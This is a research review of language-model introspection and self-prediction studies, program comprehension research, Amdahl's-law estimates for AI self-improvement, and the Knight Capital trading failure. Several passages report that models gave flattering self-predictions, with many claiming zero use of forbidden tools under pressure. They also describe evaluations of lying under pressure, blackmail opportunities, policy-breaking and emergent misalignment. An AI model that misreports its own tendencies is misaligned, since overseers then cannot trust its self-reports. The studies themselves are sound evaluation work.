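It is also unclear how much skill the task takes. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected patterns into one of nine sentences and trained a simple linear classifier to find the sentence from the model's activations. Early in training the open model OLMo 3 32B, the classifier was right 98% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11%. By the end of base training, the model's answers were right 90% of the time. Before training, when the weights were random, a classifier was right 37% of the time. An injection of this size leaves an easily found trace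 in almost any network of this type, and a model could learn to report it without any wider ability to examine its own computation.

### Reports about ordinary activations

Someone working on a model mostly wants to know about the activations it produces by itself. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report how strongly a particular neuron had responded to a particular word. With ordinary training, the reports were accurate. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to estimate the value from other signals that usually accompany it, a shortcut the researchers call causal bypass. A model could also fail the opposite way, by reporting overwritten values correctly and natural ones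 badly, in which case it would be detecting anomalies without being able to read its normal state.

Tang and colleagues largely fixed the shortcut by overwriting values during training too, and teaching the model to report the new values. This also made its reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill did not extend to neurons or layers left out of the training.

Accurate reports can also emerge without training in self-report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for invented characters with hidden preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa cares about the noise and price of a washing machine. The model soon chose well, but its descriptions of the preferences barely matched its choices, with a correlation of 0.25. After three times as much training, the correlation was 0.83. In models whose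 descriptions matched their choices, choosing and describing shared more components than in other models. That overlap could help researchers identify trustworthy self-reports when they can't check the content.

### What an engineer would learn

A model that reliably detected disturbances might alert an engineer to tampering with its activations during a conversation. The engineer would still have to find out which part of the network was affected, what that part normally does and what change would improve it. An injection is also temporary, unlike most changes to a model's design.

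Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, tested a lasting change to the weights. They quantized four models, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory but makes the weights less precise. They then asked the models whether they were quantized and how many bits their weights had. The models could not tell reliably, even when given samples of their own writing. Yet a linear classifier could distinguish the versions almost perfectly from the activations just after the first quantized layer. Training taught the models to report their precision, but this ability did not carry over to quantization methods absent from the training.

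In the injection experiments, a model therefore has an advantage over people who see only its text. But the engineers who develop it can read its activations, and with a simple classifier they can detect some changes better than the model does.

Models can learn to report other facts about their processing. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer sends every token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. An engineer can read from a log which expert a given layer ranked highest for a given word. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report this themselves, which they cannot do by default.

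## Whether a model can predict its own behaviour

A model could know how it tends to behave without being able to report its activations, just as people can know they are bad at mental arithmetic without knowing anything about neurons. Knowledge of its behaviour may be more useful for improvement, since a model that knew when it goes wrong could tell its developers what to fix. It is also easier to check, because researchers can ask the model what it would do, then run it and compare.

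### Predicting a single answer

The standard test comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues' *Looking Inward* (2024). They gave a model a prompt such as "Near the summits of Mount" and asked what the second character of its reply would be. If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

Models were at first poor at predicting their own behaviour, so the researchers fine-tuned them, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on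 GPT-4o. Training on more examples did not close the gap between a model's predictions of itself and the other model's predictions of it.

The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it anything about itself. Afterwards, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, so it wasn't just repeating a memorized description.

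Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself, with earlier layers computing the reply and later layers extracting the property it was asked about. This would explain why models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a story takes many tokens to produce. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user questioned it. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

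*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage without fine-tuning. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks. A model predicts a particular word of its reply, predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it would take after reasoning in writing, identifies which of several phrasings of a question led to a given reply, and writes clues to help a fresh copy of itself guess a secret word. On average, models did better on themselves than other models did on them (p = 0.021).

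Another of their experiments suggests one way this could happen. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with arbitrary words. When they asked it what its first word would be, it tended to give the right one, though it had never seen that kind of question. The training may simply have tied each word to its question, so that the model produces the word whether it is answering the question or predicting its answer.

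Predicting a one-word answer has little practical value because, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who wants the answer can run the model.

### Describing a learned habit

A habit that shows up across many situations takes longer to measure, so a model's own description of it would be more useful. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious choices, without any statement of which tendency the examples showed. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the models could afterwards describe themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that a model trained on insecure code could likewise state, "The code I write is insecure".

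A model's description of its own behaviour can also change when later training changes that behaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, a kind of training known to make models more toxic in general. The resulting models rated themselves as more harmful than the original model rated itself. After corrective training, they rated themselves as less harmful than before it.

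Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could give numbers, using invented characters with hidden preferences, as Atkinson and colleagues later did. Each of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, had a random preference between −100 and +100 for each of five attributes. The character takes whichever option has the higher total

p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅,

where p is the preference for an attribute and x is how much of it the option has. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from 50 choices per character and never saw the preferences themselves.

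The researchers inferred the models' learned preferences from new choices, then asked the models to state those preferences in separate conversations, where they could not see their choices. The correlation between stated and actual preferences was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The original models, guessing from common sense, scored 0.10 and −0.01. Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also improved reports about characters absent from all the training, whose preferences the models had to make up. The best result for people on this kind of task is about 0.8.

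Researchers disagree about what this shows. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey writes that a model needs privileged access to its own internals to describe itself as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues are more cautious, because training a model to make certain choices might, as a side effect, train it to describe those choices correctly without introspection.

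*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small adjustment to the weights is enough to produce this kind of self-description, and that the patterns behind it differ from one domain to another. This fits the cautious reading, because it makes self-description look less like a general ability to inspect oneself. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) points out that the ability is also unreliable in models without special training for it.

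### Twelve models and nine evaluations

In these experiments, researchers had just trained the habit into the model. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) instead asked models about behaviour they already had. It tested six small and medium-sized models and three frontier models. It counted each frontier model twice, once with written reasoning and once without, for a total of twelve.

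Seven of the nine evaluations cover accuracy on exam questions, giving up a correct answer when a user disagrees, choosing a wrong answer that earns more points, demographic bias, lying under pressure, using forbidden tools, and extreme scenarios with opportunities for blackmail. The other two come from a simulated airline service desk and count how often the model breaks company policy or passes the customer to a person.

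Each evaluation has several conditions. In the one that measures how often a model gives up correct answers, the conditions are exam subjects, and a model might give in 10% of the time in one subject and 40% in another. The model predicts its rate for each condition, and Blandfort and Pawar calculate the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across conditions. This shows whether the model can predict where it is more likely to misbehave or fail.

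A positive correlation is not enough to show self-knowledge, because most models find the same subjects hard. The researchers therefore asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", checked how well other models' answers about themselves fitted the model being tested, and gave that model's record to an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4.

| Information given | Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
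|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
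| The exact test items | Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Their average, without asking any model | 0.53 |

Models could predict almost nothing about their own behaviour from a description alone. Seeing the exact items helped, but questions about AI agents in general worked just as well. The 0.35 for other models' answers is partly due to averaging, which removes some of the individual models' errors. In a fairer comparison, which takes models one at a time, a model's answers fitted its own behaviour at 0.27 and other models' behaviour at 0.25.

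There was something to know about the individual models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliably measurable variation is specific to a model as

1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The result is only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, so a model that knows which subjects are hard for AI in general knows nearly everything there is to know. On the airline evaluations, it reaches about 0.97.

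On those airline evaluations, models' answers predicted their behaviour better when they were asked about themselves than about AI agents in general. The correlations were 0.11 against −0.09 for breaking policy, and 0.22 against 0.02 for transferring customers. But other models' answers did about as well or better, at 0.24 and 0.21, and each correlation is based on only seven conditions. Models also saw only the start of these long conversations, which makes prediction hard for anyone.

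Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. For behaviours where a high rate would be harmful, models that saw only a description predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When asked how often they would use forbidden tools under pressure, many answered zero.

### Why larger models and more training did not help

The frontier models were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the four evaluations suited to the comparison, they scored 0.36 when they saw the exact items, compared with 0.32 for the smaller models. The difference is not statistically significant, though the study is too small to rule out a modest improvement. The frontier models' predictions of their own behaviour also fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well.

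Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text about them. A larger model can learn that picture better and apply it more skilfully. But neither predicting text nor learning from rated answers rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies, so there is no obvious reason why larger models would know their own tendencies better.

The researchers therefore tried to train four models to predict their own behaviour, fine-tuning them on records of how often each answered yes to various families of questions. The models learned to predict these rates, but the training also changed how often they answered yes. The same weights produce both the prediction and the behaviour, so adjusting them to correct the prediction can also change the behaviour. Llama's behaviour changed about five times as much as Gemma's, and its predictions partly described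 how it had behaved before the training. Li and colleagues had the same difficulty with models trained to explain their own features.

In principle, a developer could measure the model's behaviour again, retrain the model on the new record and repeat until the description and the behaviour agree. For Gemma, they nearly agreed after one round.

But the training improved only the kind of prediction it covered. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' exercise, Llama-3.3-70B went from 45.8% to 73.6% correct in predicting its answers to single prompts. Its descriptions of its general behaviour hardly improved, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19.

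One hypothesis for the difference is that a model's activations already contain much of the coming answer when it processes a prompt, so training only has to teach the model to report it. How often the model gives in to users across a whole subject depends on many separate runs, and no single run need contain that rate. The weights produce the rate without storing it as a number. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis by looking for such rates in the activations.

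### A stricter definition of introspection

Some of the disagreement is about what should count as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) proposed a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it describes an internal state correctly and the state helped cause the description. The paper's example is temperature, a setting in the software that picks each token. The higher the temperature, the more often the software picks improbable tokens. Google's Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low.

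Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object with an example in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. If a doctor takes a sleeping patient's temperature and shows the patient the thermometer afterwards, the patient can correctly say whether they have a fever. The fever caused the answer, but anyone else could have read the thermometer too. Song and colleagues therefore count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

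Researchers repeated the elephant test with four GPT and Gemini models, varying the temperature and the kind of sentence requested. Models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when it asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models judged their own sentences no better than other models did, and neither did better than chance.

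Temperature is a hard case because the software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities. A model could still have an advantage over outsiders by comparing the chosen tokens with the probabilities it gave them, but these models showed no sign of doing so. The result provides little evidence about states that arise inside the network.

Song and colleagues cite the results of Binder and colleagues as evidence of privileged access, but even that is doubtful under Song and colleagues' own definition. Running Llama to get a short answer takes about as much computation as asking Llama to predict it, and is more reliable. On this view, self-prediction would matter most for behaviour that takes a lot of computation to observe, which is the behaviour models have been worst at predicting.

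### How far the designs explain the results

The strongest positive results concern either one short answer or a habit that researchers had just trained into the model. Blandfort and Pawar instead asked about existing tendencies across many situations. These findings can all be true at once. But the type of question does not explain all the differences between studies, since two studies of how models respond to changes in a prompt also reached different conclusions.

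Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for the causes of odd behaviour in ordinary use. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. They also trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour. After training, the models did this about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversation. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on each other's records, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

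Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did find an advantage. A model made a judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained it. Other models then predicted its judgement on a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the value of an explanation as the share of the possible improvement that it delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

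The strongest models' own explanations scored 30% to 36% for usefulness across five model families. Explanations from models in other families that had made the same judgement scored 28% to 33%. The models' own explanations did better in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so most of what makes an explanation useful is also available to other models.

Mayne and colleagues deliberately left out models from the same family, so a closely related model might have explained the judgements just as well. In Li and colleagues' work, the earlier Llama release explained features just as well.

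Karvonen and colleagues also show that the alternative, having an AI agent edit the prompt and rerun the model, costs roughly $1 to $2 for a complete investigation of one odd behaviour.

### What models know about their origin

Facts about a model's origin should be easier for it to get right, since they don't change between prompts. But Krishna and Jain (2026) report in *STEMMA* that sixteen models stated a wrong identity in 0% to 82% of conversations under adversarial questioning, depending on the model. The rate for Kimi, a Chinese model, fell from 61% to 11% between two versions, which suggests that developers can largely correct such errors.

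Models are also bad at recognizing their own writing. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models write texts and then pick the author of each text from a list of all ten. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, and random guessing would give 10%. For the longer texts, they picked a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time, though those models had written only 40% of the texts. Some other studies have found recognition slightly above chance. Blandfort and Pawar note that ordinary classifiers can identify the source of a text with high accuracy, so the texts do contain clues.

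GPT-5, one of the ten models, ruled itself out when explaining a choice: "OpenAI's gpt-5 isn't released yet, so that's not real." This is a natural mistake for a model whose training text mostly predates it.

A developer can easily give a model its name, either in later training examples or in the instructions that come with each conversation. Binder and colleagues think a statement such as "I am GPT-4o" probably comes from one of these sources. The developer could also include a description of the training recipe, since people write that before training starts.

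A model's training text cannot describe how that training turned out, because nobody knows which skills the finished model has, or which mistakes it still makes, until the weights are final. If the developer then trains the model on such a description, the weights change again, and the description applies to the previous version. A list of the model's weaknesses may then be out of date, although facts such as its name would still be correct.

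Giving the model the account to read avoids this problem, because reading a document does not alter the weights. An agent inside an AI company could open the training logs and test results for the version it runs on. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a system able to look up its own behavioural record could describe itself accurately without any introspection. Other models could read the same record, though, and in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment Claude Sonnet 4 made better predictions from it than the models whose behaviour was recorded.

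## What it costs programmers to understand code they did not write

An AI would have to read the code for its training, infrastructure and scaffold to learn how they work, as a new employee would, because even perfect introspection would not reveal this. Software researchers use the term "program comprehension" for finding out what existing code does, and why, before changing it. They have measured how much of a programmer's time it takes.

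### Recording 78 programmers for two weeks

Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring program comprehension*, recorded 3,148 working hours of 78 professional programmers at two Chinese outsourcing companies. The programmers' seven projects ranged from 300,000 to 11 million lines of code.

Software on each computer logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in web browsers, document editors and the development environment, the program in which people write, run and debug code. It then grouped actions no more than a second apart into bursts and sorted the bursts by what the programmer was doing:

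- **Editing** was mostly ordinary typing.
- **Navigation** included searching, following links and picking files from a list.
- **Comprehension** included checking a program's output, stepping through it in a debugger, and moving the mouse without clicking, which people often do as they read.

Pauses of one second to five minutes between bursts also counted as comprehension, on the assumption that the programmer was reading or thinking.

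On average, programmers spent 58% of their time on comprehension, 24% on navigation and 5% on editing. Navigation is often part of understanding a program, and counting it as comprehension raises that share to 82%.

The result doesn't depend much on the one-second limit. Raising it from half a second to a second and a half lowered the comprehension share from 61% to 53%. The result depends much more on the assumption about pauses, since someone who stops for two minutes may be puzzling over old code, planning new code or looking at a phone. Two programmers each labelled what they had been doing in four hours of screen video, and their labels gave almost the same shares as the software.

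Only part of this time went on existing code. Of the 58 percentage points, 20 were in the development environment, 27 were in web browsers, where programmers looked up error messages, tested web pages and read email, and 10 were in document editors.

Programmers with less than three years' experience spent 66% of their time understanding code, those with three to five years 56%, and those with more than five years 44%. One senior programmer told the researchers that a requirements document was often enough to predict what the code would look like, because most projects were similar. An unfamiliar kind of project would still take this programmer a long time. So experience may help largely because programmers have seen similar systems before.

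The same programmer doubted the finding about experience, because senior staff review other people's code and design whole systems, which takes more understanding. The percentages can't resolve this, because they measure how people divided their time, and senior programmers may have had different work to do.

The researchers excluded one newcomer as an outlier. This person had worked 96 hours in the two weeks, trying to get to know the project.

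### Estimates from other studies

Xia and colleagues adapted their method from *I Know What You Did Last Summer*, in which Minelli, Mocci and Lanza recorded 18 programmers for about 200 hours in a development environment called Pharo. Understanding took about 70% of the time, and editing again took 5%. But more than half of the sessions came from one PhD student, and pauses made up about 66 of the 70 percentage points.

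These programmers were also working on their own projects, so they presumably knew much of the code already. Minelli and colleagues describe the pauses as time for reflecting on code just written and planning what to do next. Their figure therefore includes a good deal of thinking that a program's own author also has to do, and the same is probably true of the 58%.

In *Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (2019), Wilson, Senin and colleagues gave 17 graduate students two open-source programs that were new to all of them, a text editor of about 100,000 lines and a reference manager of about 78,000. Each student made one change to each program, such as adding timestamps to a log. Over the 34 changes, the median share of time spent understanding the code was 50%, and individual shares ranged from 19% to 97%.

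Before the second change, the researchers taught the students to find where the relevant concept appears in the code and then check which neighbouring parts the change would affect. A software tool helped them keep track. Average comprehension time fell from 374 minutes per change to 127. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because every student made the untrained change first. But the logs show that before the training, students spent a lot of time studying code unrelated to their task. Much of the time it takes to understand an unfamiliar program seems to go into finding the part that matters.

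Roehm, Tiarks and colleagues watched 28 programmers at seven companies for *How Do Professional Developers Comprehend Software?* Maalej, Tiarks and colleagues (2014) added a survey with 1,477 respondents in *On the Comprehension of Program Comprehension*. Neither study measured the share of time programmers spend understanding code. Programmers preferred to learn about code by asking a colleague face to face, and they often passed on what they knew in informal comments. The researchers saw nobody use the specialized tools that other researchers had built to help people understand programs, and the programmers seemed not to know such tools existed.

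These studies support an estimate that programmers spend roughly half their time understanding code, with wide variation. A more exact figure would need agreement on what counts as comprehension, but Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, points out that the field has no agreed definition and that common measures of how well someone understands code mostly don't correlate with one another.

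### How programmers form a mental model

A programmer's mental model of a program is their working picture of what its parts do and how they fit together. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) compared six theories of how people build one.

People tend to make sense of unfamiliar code from the bottom up. They read a few lines, work out what the lines do together and remember them under a single label, a process called chunking. In an operating system, for example, a programmer might recognize some lines as a queue of waiting jobs, then see that the queue, a timer and a rule for choosing the next job form a scheduler that gives each job a turn. The programmer can then think about the scheduler as one part of how the operating system manages running programs, without keeping its individual lines in mind.

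Programmers reading a familiar kind of program can work from the top down, guessing what it must contain and looking for evidence. Certain details, called beacons, suggest what a whole function does. For instance, a loop that keeps swapping two values is probably sorting something. Programmers switch between working from the top down and from the bottom up as their guesses succeed or fail. Experts lose part of their advantage when code is written in an unusual way, because it doesn't match the patterns they know.

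Most of the evidence for these theories came from short programs. von Mayrhauser and Vans found only one experiment on a program of more than 40,000 lines. Wyrich describes an early study in which some programmers traced how data moved through a whole program, while others read only what they thought they needed. Those who traced everything were more successful at changing the program, but nobody can trace everything in a program of several million lines.

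In *Understanding Large-Scale Software*, Levy and Feitelson interviewed 11 experienced developers, managers and software architects to find out what understanding means at that scale. Most distinguished between knowing what a part does, which is enough to use it, and knowing how it works, which is usually necessary to change it. Some described a further level, which Levy and Feitelson call "unboxable", that consists of the original programmer's assumptions and intentions. Nobody can reconstruct these from the code alone, so the team loses them when that programmer leaves.

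The interviewees also wanted to understand as little as possible. Good design helps by letting people use one part without knowing how the others work, but it never succeeds completely. A function may change something elsewhere in the program, or become too slow in certain conditions, and then the person using it has to read its code.

*Maintaining Mental Models* (LaToza, Venolia and DeLine, 2006) similarly reports that programmers at Microsoft put great effort into recovering knowledge about code, by exploring it and interrupting their colleagues. They then kept what they had learned in their heads, so the next person had to start again.

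### Naur's argument that the builders hold the knowledge

LaToza and colleagues described knowledge that programmers had not written down. In his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers cannot write down all such knowledge.

Naur argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' minds, and that the code and documents are secondary. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the real-world activity it supports, say why each part is as it is, and see how best to fit in a new requirement. Fitting it in well depends on noticing that it resembles something the program already does. Naur thought that no set of rules could capture this kind of resemblance, so no document could replace a person who sees it.

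Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. A second team set out to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. They had the full code, extensive documentation and advice from the original team, but they often proposed additions that ignored what the existing design could already do and would have damaged it. The original team saw these problems at once and found simple solutions within the design. Years later, after other programmers had taken over without the original team's guidance, Naur found that the design was still visible but that additions with no clear structure had made it ineffective.

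Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A new team cannot fully rebuild the theory from documents, and Naur thought the team would often do better to write a new program.

Wilson and colleagues' experiment is evidence against the strong form of this claim. After training, students took an average of under five hours to make working changes to two programs they had never seen before. They must have recovered enough of the theory to make those changes. Naur could reply that the later additions to the compiler presumably worked too, and that the damage took years to appear. The researchers checked that each student's change ran correctly, but we can't tell from a single change how many such changes would affect the design.

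A more general objection is that most changes may not require the part of a programmer's understanding that nobody can write down. Levy and Feitelson's interviewees thought that a good design document should record the programmer's intentions, though such documents are often missing or out of date. One interviewee described automated tests as an "automation of understanding", because a newcomer can change the code, run the tests and see whether anything else has broken. Others did not recommend relying on tests in this way.

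People can also pass on some know-how without putting it into words. *GazePrinter* (Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues, 2026) recorded where experts looked while studying a program and showed this to novices working on the same code. In an experiment with 40 novices, those who saw the display read the files in an order closer to the experts'. They also seemed to need less time.

In Naur's terms, a program written by an AI model can lose its builder within an hour, because a model normally remembers nothing from one session to the next. But anyone who has kept the weights and the full transcript can load the transcript back into the same model and largely restore the state it was in when it wrote the code. No company can do that with a programmer who has left. The method works only if the transcript fits in the context window, and one session may have covered only a small part of a large system.

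### What a tenfold speed-up would gain

Suppose a programmer spends 58 hours of a 100-hour job understanding the code. If an AI made everything else ten times faster, the other 42 hours would shrink to 4.2 and the job would take 62.2 hours, a 1.6-fold speedup. If the AI made only the understanding ten times faster, the 58 hours would shrink to 5.8 and the job would take 47.8 hours, a 2.1-fold speedup.

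Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes k times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

Even if everything except comprehension took no time, programmers would work only 1.7 times as fast. Editing takes 5% of their time, so making it ten times faster would save less than five hours in a hundred.

The answer changes with the share of time that comprehension takes:

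| Who or what the share describes | Comprehension share | Gain if everything else is 10 times faster | Gain if comprehension is 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals with over 5 years' experience | 44% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Students' changes to unfamiliar programs (median) | 50% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| All 78 professionals | 58% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Professionals with under 3 years' experience | 66% | 1.4 | 2.5 |
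| Pharo programmers | 70% | 1.4 | 2.7 |

For the most experienced professionals, speeding up the other work would help more.

The calculation treats comprehension and the rest of the work as independent, but each affects the other. If an AI writes code faster, somebody has more new code to understand. An AI can also save time by skipping comprehension, but mistakes may then take up more time later. The 58% covers only time at a computer, excluding long breaks and meetings, so the effect on a whole project would be smaller.

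Within these limits, the calculation shows how the need to understand existing code could slow an AI that improves its own code. An AI that wrote code a thousand times faster than people, but understood existing code no faster, would finish the average job less than twice as fast as they do.

### Causes in people and causes in the system

Whether an AI has the same bottleneck depends on why comprehension takes people so long. Xia and colleagues examined 200 sessions in which a programmer spent more than 20 minutes trying to understand code. The code had few or no comments in 46% of the sessions, documents were missing or unclear in 40%, names in the code meant little in 38%, and a single piece of code was very long in 32%. In one case, a programmer had named five file readers "br1" to "br5", and a colleague kept going back to check which was which.

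The researchers did not compare these sessions with shorter ones, so the problems may be just as common in code that people understand quickly. *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study* also reports that comments tend to appear in large, complex code, and that code length may explain some earlier findings about what makes code hard to read.

Understanding unfamiliar code takes programmers a long time partly because people read slowly and forget things. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 380 days to read the 11 million lines of the largest project in the study. Eight of the ten programmers Xia and colleagues interviewed complained about switching between the browser, documents and code, partly because they lost track of what they had been looking for.

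Staff turnover adds to the time programmers spend understanding code, because each newcomer has to learn the system. One interviewee said that half the team sometimes left a project once the product was released. Programmers on released products spent about 63% of their time understanding code, compared with about 54% for those on products still in development. But most programmers on released products wrote in Java and most of the others wrote in C#, so turnover may not explain the difference.

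An AI reads much faster than a person, and many copies can read at once, but it has memory limits of its own. At roughly ten tokens a line, those 11 million lines would fill about 110 context windows of a million tokens each. No copy could hold the whole program in its context window, so the copies would have to summarize their parts for one another, and a summary may leave out an important detail.

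Other causes lie in the system itself, and a better reader would still have to deal with them. Size is partly a cause of this kind, since more parts can affect one another in more ways. Dependencies on other people's code also add to the work. Across the seven projects, the number of outside libraries correlated at 0.88 with the share of time spent on comprehension, though seven projects is a very small sample. The hardest dependencies to find are those that don't appear where a programmer would look, such as when a function uses up memory that another part needs.

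Unrecorded reasons are even harder to recover. Levy and Feitelson's interviewees said that a system's structure may reflect needs and constraints that disappeared long ago. Documentation could explain these, but it often describes an earlier version of the system. One interviewee said people could still fix bugs in some old parts of a program, although nobody understood the reasoning behind those parts. An AI would be in the same position. It could look for clues in the code and its history, or change something and see what breaks.

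## Forgotten code and outdated documents: Knight Capital in 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes of unintended trading on 1 August 2012. A software update had reactivated code the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight's engineers could have read the code at any time, but apparently none of them knew what it would do if it ran again.

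The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated and published a step-by-step account in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay $12 million, as the SEC (2013) announced. The SEC wanted to know whether Knight had adequate risk controls, so the order covers missing procedures in much more detail than it covers what individual engineers knew.

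### How the update failed

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its program SMARS received customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. One function in SMARS, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded so far and stopped sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order.

In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers, where an order carrying a certain yes/no flag could still start it. Later engineers needed to know this, and Knight could have recorded it in a comment beside the code or in a list of what each flag did.

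In 2005 engineers moved the counting function to an earlier point in SMARS. Power Peg could then no longer detect when an order was complete, so if it ever ran again it would keep sending small orders. Knight didn't retest Power Peg, so it didn't discover the problem. An automated test would have started failing after the change, recording the problem even if nobody wrote it down.

In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch a programme for small investors' orders. Knight wrote new code for it, which was meant to replace Power Peg, and reused Power Peg's flag. The flag started the new function on servers with the new code, but it still started Power Peg on servers with the old code. The change was safe only if every server had the new code before the first flagged order arrived. Written deployment procedures were the obvious place to state that condition, but Knight had none for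 SMARS.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work. Comparing the files on the eight servers would have revealed the mistake. Reading the new code would not have, because the problem was on the server that didn't have it.

From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, Knight's own systems sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails citing the error "Power Peg disabled". The market did not open until 9:30, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

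After the market opened, the eighth server sent millions of small orders in response to 212 customer orders, resulting in 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades for each customer order. Staff saw the shares piling up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit did not stop trading automatically, and the monitoring screen did not display it, so anyone watching had to know the limit already.

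In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Flagged orders were still arriving, so Power Peg started on those servers too. Undoing a recent change is a common way to limit the damage from an update, but it works only if the old version is still safe. Knight's old code had become dangerous because the orders it received had changed.

Knight could have prevented most of the loss without anyone understanding Power Peg. The SEC points out that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a check would have caught any fault that multiplied orders, even one nobody had foreseen.

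### Why documents go out of date

SEC rules required Knight to have a written description of its risk controls, but the description was incomplete and partly inaccurate. Staff had to spend considerable time correcting it before they could evaluate the controls.

This is common in software because nothing forces people to update a document when the code changes. If somebody deletes a function, a program that still calls it will usually crash, but a document that still mentions it causes no error, so its writers may never notice.

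Tan, Wagner and Treude measured one form of this documentation decay in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022). They examined the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and 2,279 Google projects hosted there. They extracted the names of functions, variables and files from each project's documentation, and counted a name as outdated if it had been in the code when somebody last updated the document but had since disappeared. Of the most popular projects, 28.9% had at least one outdated name at the time of the study, and 82.3% had had one at some point. The names typically stayed outdated for years before anyone fixed them. Programmers on Google's glog project, for example, renamed a setting in 2018, but an installation guide kept the old name. When Tan and colleagues reported it, the maintainer deleted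 the guide.
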